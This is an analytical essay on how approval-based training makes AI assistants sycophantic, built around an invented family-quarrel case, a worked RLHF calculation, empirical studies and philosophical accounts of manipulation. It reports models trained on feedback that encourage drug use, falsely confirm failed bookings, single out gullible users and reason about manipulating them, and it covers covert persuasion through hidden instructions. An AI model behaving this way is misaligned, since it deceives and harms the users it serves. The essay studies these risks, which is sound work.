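# Training AI assistants for user approval: manipulation, responsibility and design duties

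## How assistants are trained for approval, and who is involved

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. It is then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training uses people's reactions. Paid raters say which of two answers they prefer, users click a thumbs-up, and companies count who comes back the next day. Approval training is any training in which a model's reward (the number that training pushes the model to increase) depends on whether people like its answers, measured in any of these ways.

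The method works well enough that the whole industry adopted it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper from OpenAI, reported that it improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger. Experiments since 2023 have also documented a side effect, which is that assistants trained this way tend to tell users what they would like to hear. A person who acts on such an answer may come to harm. Whether anyone has manipulated that person, and who should be held responsible for the harm, depends partly on how the training works and on who controls which part of it.

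This side effect is usually called sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, need something they can count, so they study agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. That definition suits questions with a right answer better than personal advice, since a person asking about a family quarrel may have all the facts right and still be judging badly. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define sycophancy more broadly as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts, and they distinguish validation of facts, of evaluations and of feelings.

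For moral argument, sycophancy can be defined as an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, nor is speaking gently to someone in grief. The boundary is not sharp, however. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the lack of a settled definition, and note that sycophancy overlaps with ordinary personalisation and that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The word can also wrongly suggest intent. A human sycophant flatters to get something, but Du and colleagues point out that a model's sycophancy emerges from its training data and what the developer chose to optimise, not from a scheme to gain something.

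### From comparisons to a reward

The developer starts with a model that already gives passable answers. For each of many messages the model produces two answers, and a rater picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the preference model, on these choices. It takes a message and an answer and returns a single number, a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict what the raters chose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual link between scores and choices, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

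probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Next the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. An assistant that chased the score without restraint would drift towards strange text on which the preference model is no longer accurate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training maximises

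average score − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β is the penalty weight. This problem has an exact solution. In the best possible assistant, the probability of each answer is proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × e^(score / β)

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the right, and the model can either agree or raise doubts. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The starting model agrees 10% of the time, and the penalty weight is 0.1.

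1. The score gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, that is, of 1.5. This is about 0.41.
2. Dividing the gap by the penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies it by ten, to about 4.05.
3. The agreeing answer therefore gains a factor of e^4.05 over the doubting one. That is the same as 1.5 to the tenth power, about 57.7.
4. The starting odds of agreement were 1 to 9. The new odds are 57.7 to 9, and 57.7 / (57.7 + 9) is about 86%.

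A mild leaning among raters has turned an assistant that agreed one time in ten into one that agrees more than eight times in ten. Nobody preferred agreement that strongly. The optimisation does not aim to reproduce the raters' 60 to 40 split; it aims for a high score, and the agreeing answer scores higher every time. Only the penalty holds it back. With a penalty weight of 1 the same raters would have moved agreement from 10% to just 14%. Had the raters leaned the other way, 40 to 60, the weight of 0.1 would have cut agreement to about 0.2%. (Shapira and colleagues write the same formula with β standing for the inverse of the penalty weight, so that a large β in their paper means strong optimisation.)

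The formula assumes a preference model with unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the exact optimum, and Shapira and colleagues concede that deployed systems have neither. Finite data and limited models introduce other errors, including reward hacking, where the assistant learns a trick that earns a high score without making its answers good. The result also depends on the starting model. With the same raters and penalty, a model that initially agreed only once in a thousand times would end up agreeing about 5% of the time.

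The two-answer example also leaves out the variety among agreeing answers. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Nine beat the doubting answer 60 to 40, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins once in a thousand comparisons. The agreeing answers now have a lower average score than the doubting answer, so very weak optimisation would make the assistant agree less. But at a penalty weight of 0.1, agreement still climbs to about 85%, because optimisation drops the fawning version and keeps the nine that raters like. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the average gap in scores determines whether agreement rises or falls under light optimisation, while the best-scoring answers count for more and more under heavy optimisation. A developer who checks only that raters dislike crude flattery therefore learns little about whether training will increase agreement.

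The largest omission is that developers seldom optimise a single score. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its reward signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. A signal for correctness can cancel a bias towards agreement. OpenAI believes its main reward signal did this until April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o weakened that signal's influence by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. The 86% therefore shows that a severe tendency to flatter can arise without severe bias in the raters and without anyone wanting it, but it is not a forecast for any actual assistant.

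### Benefit, satisfaction and engagement

People often describe approval training as teaching a model "what users want". That phrase runs together three kinds of evidence.

Evidence of benefit concerns whether an answer helped the user. A developer can check the result of a sum or a piece of code. Good evidence about relationship advice would have to come later and from outside the conversation, perhaps from asking the user after six months or from an experienced counsellor who had heard both sides. Such evidence is slow and expensive to gather, and developers have none for most personal questions.

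Expressed satisfaction is what people report on reading an answer, whether through a rater's choice or a user's click. It is easy to collect and gives the developer some evidence of benefit; OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people report it before the answer's consequences appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April 2025 update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, though a user can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that has served them badly, particularly if they never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

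Engagement, measured by how long people talk and whether they return, became a training target early. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels drawn automatically from user behaviour on the Chai chatbot platform and used it to reject low-scoring answers. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

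*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice on a much larger scale at Meta, in chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers' stated goal was engagement, which they measured by breadth (how regularly people use the product) and depth (how much they use it, among those who use it at all). Engagement is too indirect to use as a training target, so the main reward came from annotators who ranked answers by how engaging they were. In week-long tests on real users, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, the best of them by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Engagement may be a fair measure of success for a character that people talk to for fun, but it suits an advice service less well, since a user who got help making peace with a relative might have no reason to come back.

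In practice, signals of satisfaction and engagement overlap. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart emoji. A heart expresses satisfaction, but the team chose it partly because it was linked with engagement. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation doesn't establish whether the pleasing answers brought anyone back. When the team gave the heart signal a substantial weight, hearts rose by 28% while the score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%. A lighter weight raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. Relationship support was among the uses where hearts increased most. These figures don't measure whether the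 relationship advice improved, and the team found its heart model poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Developers know about the problem. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are concentrated. Partly for this reason, they did not optimise directly for the thumbs-up signal and used it only to help select training examples. Still, a company that earns more when people return has a financial reason to prefer the engagement signal, whether or not it benefits users.

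### Whose approval counts

A model often flatters people other than those whose preferences shaped it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a model trained with about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons between answers. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the messages came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answers. The paper adds that a customer may want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want.

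Shapira and colleagues suggest that paid annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because those answers seem kinder or because the annotators share the user's mistake. The second reason leads them to conjecture that the bias should be stronger when users rate answers to their own messages, since users always share their own opinions. They have not tested this. Han and colleagues argue for having users rather than annotators rate answers, because annotators' judgments may not reflect what ordinary users care about. They are probably right about that, but if the conjecture holds, the change would make the training signal favour agreement with users' opinions more strongly, even as it reflects their tastes more accurately.

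Raters supply the data, but the developer and the deployer, which may be the same company, decide what to do with it. The developer trains the model, choosing the signals, their weights and the penalty, and decides what to test before release. The deployer offers the model to the public in a service with its own settings, which usually include instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user does not see. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, while a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model is only a deployer. The user is the person who talks to the service. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that ethical work on assistants has focused too much on the user and the AI and too little on the developer. Where one company trains the model and another runs the service, Lange holds that each is responsible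 for what it controls, whether that is the training objectives or monitoring and later changes.

### Lena and her sister

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The following case is an invented but ordinary example of such use.

After a quarrel, Lena stops speaking to her sister. She asks an advice app, which a deployer has built on a developer's model, whether she was right to cut her sister off. Her message gives only her own side, though it mentions that her sister has twice tried to apologise. The app answers that she was right and that she deserves people who respect her. Acting on this answer, Lena blocks her sister's number and stays away from family gatherings. A year later both women are worse off because they have lost each other, and Lena had relied on her sister more than on anyone else.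 Her sister never used the app and had no chance to give her side.

The model behind the app went through approval training much like that in the worked example. Raters who had never heard of Lena slightly favoured responses that agreed with the user when they judged other people's quarrels, and optimisation turned that preference into a tendency in the model to agree with users. The case has four variants.

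- Variant A: the developer does not know that its model has this tendency.
- Variant B: the developer has measured the tendency and keeps it, because users who hear that they are right come back more often.
- Variant C: the deployer's standing instructions tell the model to side with the user.
- Variant D: Lena writes that she does not want a verdict, only support, and the app tells her she was right.

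In the first three variants, Lena can type the same message and read the same reply, word for word. These variants differ in what the companies knew and what they instructed, which Lena cannot see. Variant D differs in what Lena herself requests. Her sister's position is the same in all four.

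## What approval training has been shown to do

Lena's case depends on two causal claims: that approval training made the model more inclined to agree with her, and that its agreeable answer changed how she treated her sister. Researchers have mostly tested these claims separately, with some studying how approval training changes models and others studying how agreeable answers affect people. None of these studies measures how training a model on approval affects a user's life a year later.

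### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or proposed to do. The models responded to 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also responded to 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The study used only posts where the vote had gone against the writer.

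Human answers to the general requests endorsed the user 39% of the time, compared with about 87% for the models. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time.

The paper summarizes these results by reporting that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure is almost certainly the average of the two gaps, 48 and 51 percentage points, rather than a relative increase. A relative increase of 49% would raise a human rate of 39% only to 58%, and it would be undefined for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the research, likewise applies the 49% only to the advice requests and the Reddit posts.

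The rates, including the 87%, count only replies that took an explicit side, so for a typical model they cover just 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The human rate is zero because of how the team chose the Reddit posts, and an ordinary sample of family quarrels would show a smaller gap between models and people. The tests covered models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer models may have higher or lower rates.

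Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human side of the comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not resemble what people tell each other in ordinary life, and that humans are probably sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their response to the letter, Cheng and colleagues said the right comparison depends on the role an assistant plays. They had chosen third parties with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as a neutral outsider. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues did not settle whether friends and relatives would have agreed more or less often than strangers.

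Lena's best friend might also have told her she was right, as Meng says, but Lena would know her friend was loyal and could take that into account. An app that advises anyone who asks is better compared with an impartial adviser, and by that standard the models Cheng and colleagues tested were far too agreeable. Meng's objection also doesn't apply to their experiments on users, which compare one AI reply with another.

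### What agreement does to the person who hears it

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts in which voters had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Afterwards they rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, taking the initiative to improve the situation or changing their behaviour. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set either to agree or to disagree with them. The agreeing version endorsed users about as often as commercial systems did.

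The table gives the difference between people who received agreement and people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
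| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the experiment closest to Lena's situation. Even there, one short conversation shifted how right people felt by a full point. In the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. This may be partly because the agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view much less often. Lena's app similarly passed over her sister's two attempts to apologise.

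Participants nonetheless rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model that gave them 6 to 9% more in the imagined conflicts with varied tone and in the live chat, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A developer who trained a model on these reactions would therefore have strengthened the behaviour that made participants less willing to apologise.

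The reply's tone and label made no detectable difference to how much its agreement swayed people. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Participants who saw the adviser as objective were swayed more. So a cooler tone or a notice that the adviser is an AI would probably not have protected Lena.

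The experiments compare agreement only with disapproval. They have no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as endorsement when the team tried them. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, and agreement may have little effect of its own. If the app would otherwise have raised doubts, the experiments suggest that its agreement made Lena less likely to call her sister. They are much weaker evidence of this if she would otherwise have asked nobody.

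A rise in confidence is not always a mistake. In the imagined conflicts, outside judges had found the person in the wrong, but in the live chat participants described their own quarrels, and some may well have been right. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they steered participants towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. All the ratings concern intentions reported straight after the exchange, and a person who is unwilling to apologise then may still do so later.

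The team varied what the model told people but not how it was trained. The study therefore shows the effect of an agreeing reply, whatever made the model agree. Meng's letter goes too far in crediting the study with a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and human behaviour.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In most experiments on AI influence, researchers arrange a conversation that might never have happened otherwise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that in such conversations AI out-persuaded champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

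Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much of this power remains in everyday use. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

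Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question index, the covert effect was barely detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The difference is partly due to how rarely the subject came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the team added news stories and suggested topics to prompt it. But those who did encounter it also changed their views little, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group, and people who had more of these conversations were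 no more persuaded.

This is good evidence against the idea that an assistant can quietly steer people's opinions on whatever its owner likes. It bears less directly on Lena. She brought up her sister and asked for a verdict, so her app didn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. Her app also took her side, whereas this assistant argued against its users, and the two kinds of influence have opposite commercial effects. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to go on using it, and Velez and colleagues think such reactions would restrain a company that tried covert persuasion. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement made participants more willing to come back. Velez and colleagues also ran replies through a publicly available preference model, which scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations above openly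 argumentative replies to the same messages. Training on such scores would discourage an assistant from arguing with its users but not from agreeing with them.

The study gives reason to be careful with effects measured immediately after a conversation, as both the 21 points and the changes in willingness to apologise were. Some of that influence can last. In a side experiment, participants discussed social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably, and an initial shift of 0.168 standard deviations had declined to 0.101 three weeks later. Influence can also have consequences that remain after it fades. Once Lena had blocked her sister's number, she had fewer chances to find out that she had been wrong.

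### Whether approval training produces the agreement

Sharma and colleagues found early evidence that raters reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data, used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the raters had chosen. A match with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Even so, if Lena's raters had preferred the agreeing answer only 56% of the time, the optimisation in the worked example would have raised agreement from 10% to about 55%.

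Sharma and colleagues got less uniform results when they optimised answers against a real preference model, the one Anthropic had used for its assistant Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. But these assistants were finished products, and they may have picked up some of their deference from the human writing they learned from before any approval training.

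Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, carried out the training themselves, which gives a firmer basis for saying what caused what. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to be safe. In each round it replied to simulated users, other language models supplied a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the users' behalf, and the team trained it further on those verdicts. There were four settings:

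- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed without the user being able to see it, and users tended to react badly to news of an error.
- In requests for advice, users were undecided about a harmful act. If they went ahead they had a good experience at first and gave better feedback.
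- In political questions, users revealed their opinions and rewarded agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and endorsed extreme political views. It also confirmed bookings that had failed. Users give these false confirmations a thumbs-up because they rate them before arriving at the airport. Lena was satisfied with her answer at a similarly early stage. Several models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

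The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would reward good advice. Even when only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the model learned to recognise those users from the description of their character and encouraged only them. The formula for the best possible assistant shows why 2% is enough. Training finds the best answer to each message separately, so the other 98% of users don't affect the answers the 2% get, provided that something in the messages distinguishes the two groups. Suppose, using the figures from the worked example, that 2% of users favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 and the rest favour the doubting answer by the same margin. Agreement rises from 10% to 86% for the small group and falls to about 0.2% for everyone else. The average falls to about 1.9%, so a developer who looked only at the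 average would conclude that training had fixed the problem.

When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, the text almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and often included statements of willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent from this, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

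The main weakness of the study is that its users were simulated. The team calls the advice setting unrealistic, and the descriptions of gameable users included hints that they were gullible, although the results held without those hints. The experiments show that optimising for thumbs-up feedback can produce targeted harm when some people reward it, but they did not test how many real people would reward such replies, or how strongly. Later work partly answers this. Cheng and colleagues found that real people prefer replies that make them less willing to apologise, and when Meta's researchers trained a model to attract heart emojis from real users, its helpfulness score fell. Neither result shows a model singling out vulnerable users.

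### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case in a released product is an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a first explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The company wrote that the update had not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions would be especially harmful to someone in a family quarrel.

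Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not been looking specifically for sycophancy. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules discouraged it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

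The episode shows how approval can mislead a developer twice, first when users' clicks help to shape the model and again when the developer relies on users' approval to judge the result. A test based on approval can hardly detect a model that has become too good at pleasing people. OpenAI's position resembles that of the developer in variant A of Lena's case, because it had not measured the tendency, but OpenAI had more warning.

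The model's recovery after OpenAI restored the old version shows that the update was to blame, but not which part of it, because the restoration removed every change at once. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, including the click signal, had each looked beneficial but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. Other changes involved fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Neither of its posts gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

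### Warmth as another cause

In its first post, OpenAI also described the update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that a change of personality can make a model more sycophantic without any approval signal. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies, without having anyone rate them.

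The warmer models gave more wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The average increase across models and tests was 7.4 percentage points, although the abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points. The average increase was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user sounded sad. Training the models in the same way on cold, terse rewrites did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, so the warmth was probably responsible rather than the extra training. The warmer models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models.

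Almost all of this evidence concerns questions with a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warmer models also agree more with people who ask for personal advice. The study still matters for Lena's case. A model that tells her what she wants to hear may do so because raters rewarded agreement, because a developer wanted it to sound kind, or for both reasons, and she cannot tell which from the reply. When the team instructed three of the models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy often fell as well, though less consistently. A deployer who writes such an instruction with no wish to flatter anyone could therefore end up with a milder form of what the deployer in variant C asks for outright.

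### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues found it difficult to remove the harmful behaviour while continuing to train on user feedback. They first mixed conventional safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. The model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting almost as much as before, but it did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests had already been poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model got the same test scores as the original.

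The team also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped false confirmations, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like a false confirmation, this reply avoids the bad feedback that follows an error message, but it is much harder for a filter to detect.

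Sharma and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They began the Claude 2 preference model's input with a short dialogue in which a user explicitly asked for truthful answers. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the model selected more truthful answers than it did without the dialogue. So a developer can change what a preference model rewards without collecting new ratings, at least for questions that have a true answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they have not tested either idea.

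OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to hold back a model based on testers' judgment, even when users like it. How well those tests catch the problem will depend on which conversations they include. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could reliably spot the more blatant harmful replies if it read conversations like those used in training, but general tests missed them. The developer has those conversations, but a deployer that licenses the model usually doesn't, and Lena has only her own.

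## Manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing reason

One person can change what another does without manipulating them. A doctor can do this by explaining the results of a scan, and a mugger can do it by making a threat. So proof that the app's answer changed how Lena treated her sister would not show that anyone had manipulated her. That depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about. Some understand it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, others as influence that is hidden from the person.

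### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion narrows their options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. Someone swayed by a good argument or a threat usually knows what swayed them. Susser and colleagues class deception, which means planting a false belief, as one form of manipulation, alongside playing on emotions and exploiting the unreliable mental shortcuts that everybody uses.

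Lena's app did not obviously persuade, coerce or deceive her. It gave her a verdict with hardly any reasons, so it did not persuade her in the strict sense. It made no threats, and she could have closed it and rung her sister. The verdict may well have been false, but few people would call a friend a deceiver for sincerely misjudging a quarrel and passing on that false belief.

Whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong are separate questions. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), calls them the identification question and the evaluation question, and points out that an answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. If manipulation covered every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then it would be wrong to cheer up a friend with a joke. Susser and colleagues hold that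 manipulation always does some harm, because it interferes with how a person decides even when the decision turns out well, but they accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh the harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Resolving this dispute would not settle whether Lena's case is one of manipulation.

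### Bypassing reason

On the strictest view, a manipulator produces behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal message, flashed too briefly to notice, that makes people buy a drink, though real subliminal advertising probably has no such effect. The philosopher Eric Cave also includes influence that works through unconscious motives. He distinguishes these motives from "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation takes this form.

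Defining manipulation strictly as bypassing reason excludes almost everything that people ordinarily call manipulation. Noggle lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgment, and none of them completely stops the target from deliberating. Lena's case falls outside the definition for the same reason. She asked a question, read the answer, took it as support for a view she already leaned towards, and decided what to do about her sister. The reply may also have worked on a motive she would not have admitted to, such as a wish to avoid apologising, which would make it a partial case of what Cave describes. However, the experiments on agreeable answers did not investigate unconscious motives.

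Joseph Raz defines manipulation more loosely, writing that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This fits Lena much better. It was pleasant to be told that she deserved people who respected her, but that pleasure had no bearing on whether she had treated her sister fairly. If it made her more certain, something other than a reason influenced her deliberation.

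However, much harmless influence also works by something other than reasons. Photographs of diseased lungs may influence a smoker without telling them anything new. People dress up for a job interview, although a suit worn once is poor evidence of what they are like at work. An appeal to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine how something would feel. A good counsellor who wanted Lena to reconsider would also speak warmly, partly so that she would keep listening. One could reply that feelings can be reasonable, and that only unreasonable appeals to feeling pervert a decision. But then, as Noggle says, we still need a way to tell manipulative appeals from innocent ones, which the definition was supposed to provide.

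### Influence that the target cannot see

On the hidden-influence account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether the target is aware of it, rather than on whether it is rational. In an early version from 1981, Alan Ware held that one person manipulates another only if the target doesn't know or doesn't understand how the manipulator is affecting the choice. Alan Strudler wrote in 2005 that someone manipulates a person if they change the person's behaviour by steps that would have failed had the person known about them.

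Susser and colleagues give the fullest definition, which is that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. Susser and colleagues think this matters because people usually cope with the countless influences on them by noticing them, thinking about them and allowing for them, which they cannot do when an influence is hidden. People who later discover a hidden influence feel "played" and realise that they had not understood why they acted as they did.

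The account also has a theoretical advantage, which Klenk (2021) describes in *(Online) manipulation* before rejecting the account. Manipulation and coercion both seem to give one person some control over another, and it is hard to say how much control turns manipulation into coercion. If manipulation is always hidden and coercion is always open, there is no need to measure control to tell them apart.

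### What is hidden from Lena

Nothing in the reply itself is hidden. Lena can see that the app agrees with her and that it is being nice. She cannot see several facts about where the reply came from:

- The model agrees with most people who ask this kind of question, including many who are in the wrong.
- It does so because raters preferred agreement and training amplified their preference.
- A company may have kept the tendency for commercial reasons (variant B) or written an instruction to produce it (variant C).

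Requiring Lena to know all of this would be too demanding. Somebody buying a used car doesn't know what techniques the salesman learned, or from whom, but she can give his praise little weight because she knows he will praise the car whatever its condition. By the same standard, Lena most needs to know how often the app agrees with people who are wrong.

Suppose Lena is at first 50% confident that she was right. If an impartial adviser says "you were right" to 80% of the people who were and to 20% of those who were not, hearing it should raise her confidence to 80%. The model in the worked example agrees with about 86% of users. If that rate is the same for users who are right and users who are wrong, its agreement should leave her at 50%. A more realistic app might fall in between. If it agreed with 51% of users who were in the wrong, the rate Cheng and colleagues measured on Reddit posts,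 and with 95% of those who were in the right, its agreement should raise her confidence to about 65%. If Lena takes the app for an impartial adviser, she will be 80% confident when she should be at 50% or 65%, and she can't tell this from the reply because the wording is the same in every case.

Whether a person could "easily" become aware of an influence has to depend on whether anything prompts her to look, as well as on how long looking would take. Lena could have opened a new conversation with the app, told the story as her sister would tell it, and seen whether its answer now favored her sister. Read literally, the definition might therefore count the influence as not hidden. But a swindler whose story one phone call would disprove still manipulates a victim who has no reason to make the call. Lena likewise had no reason to test the app, because it presents itself as a source of advice.

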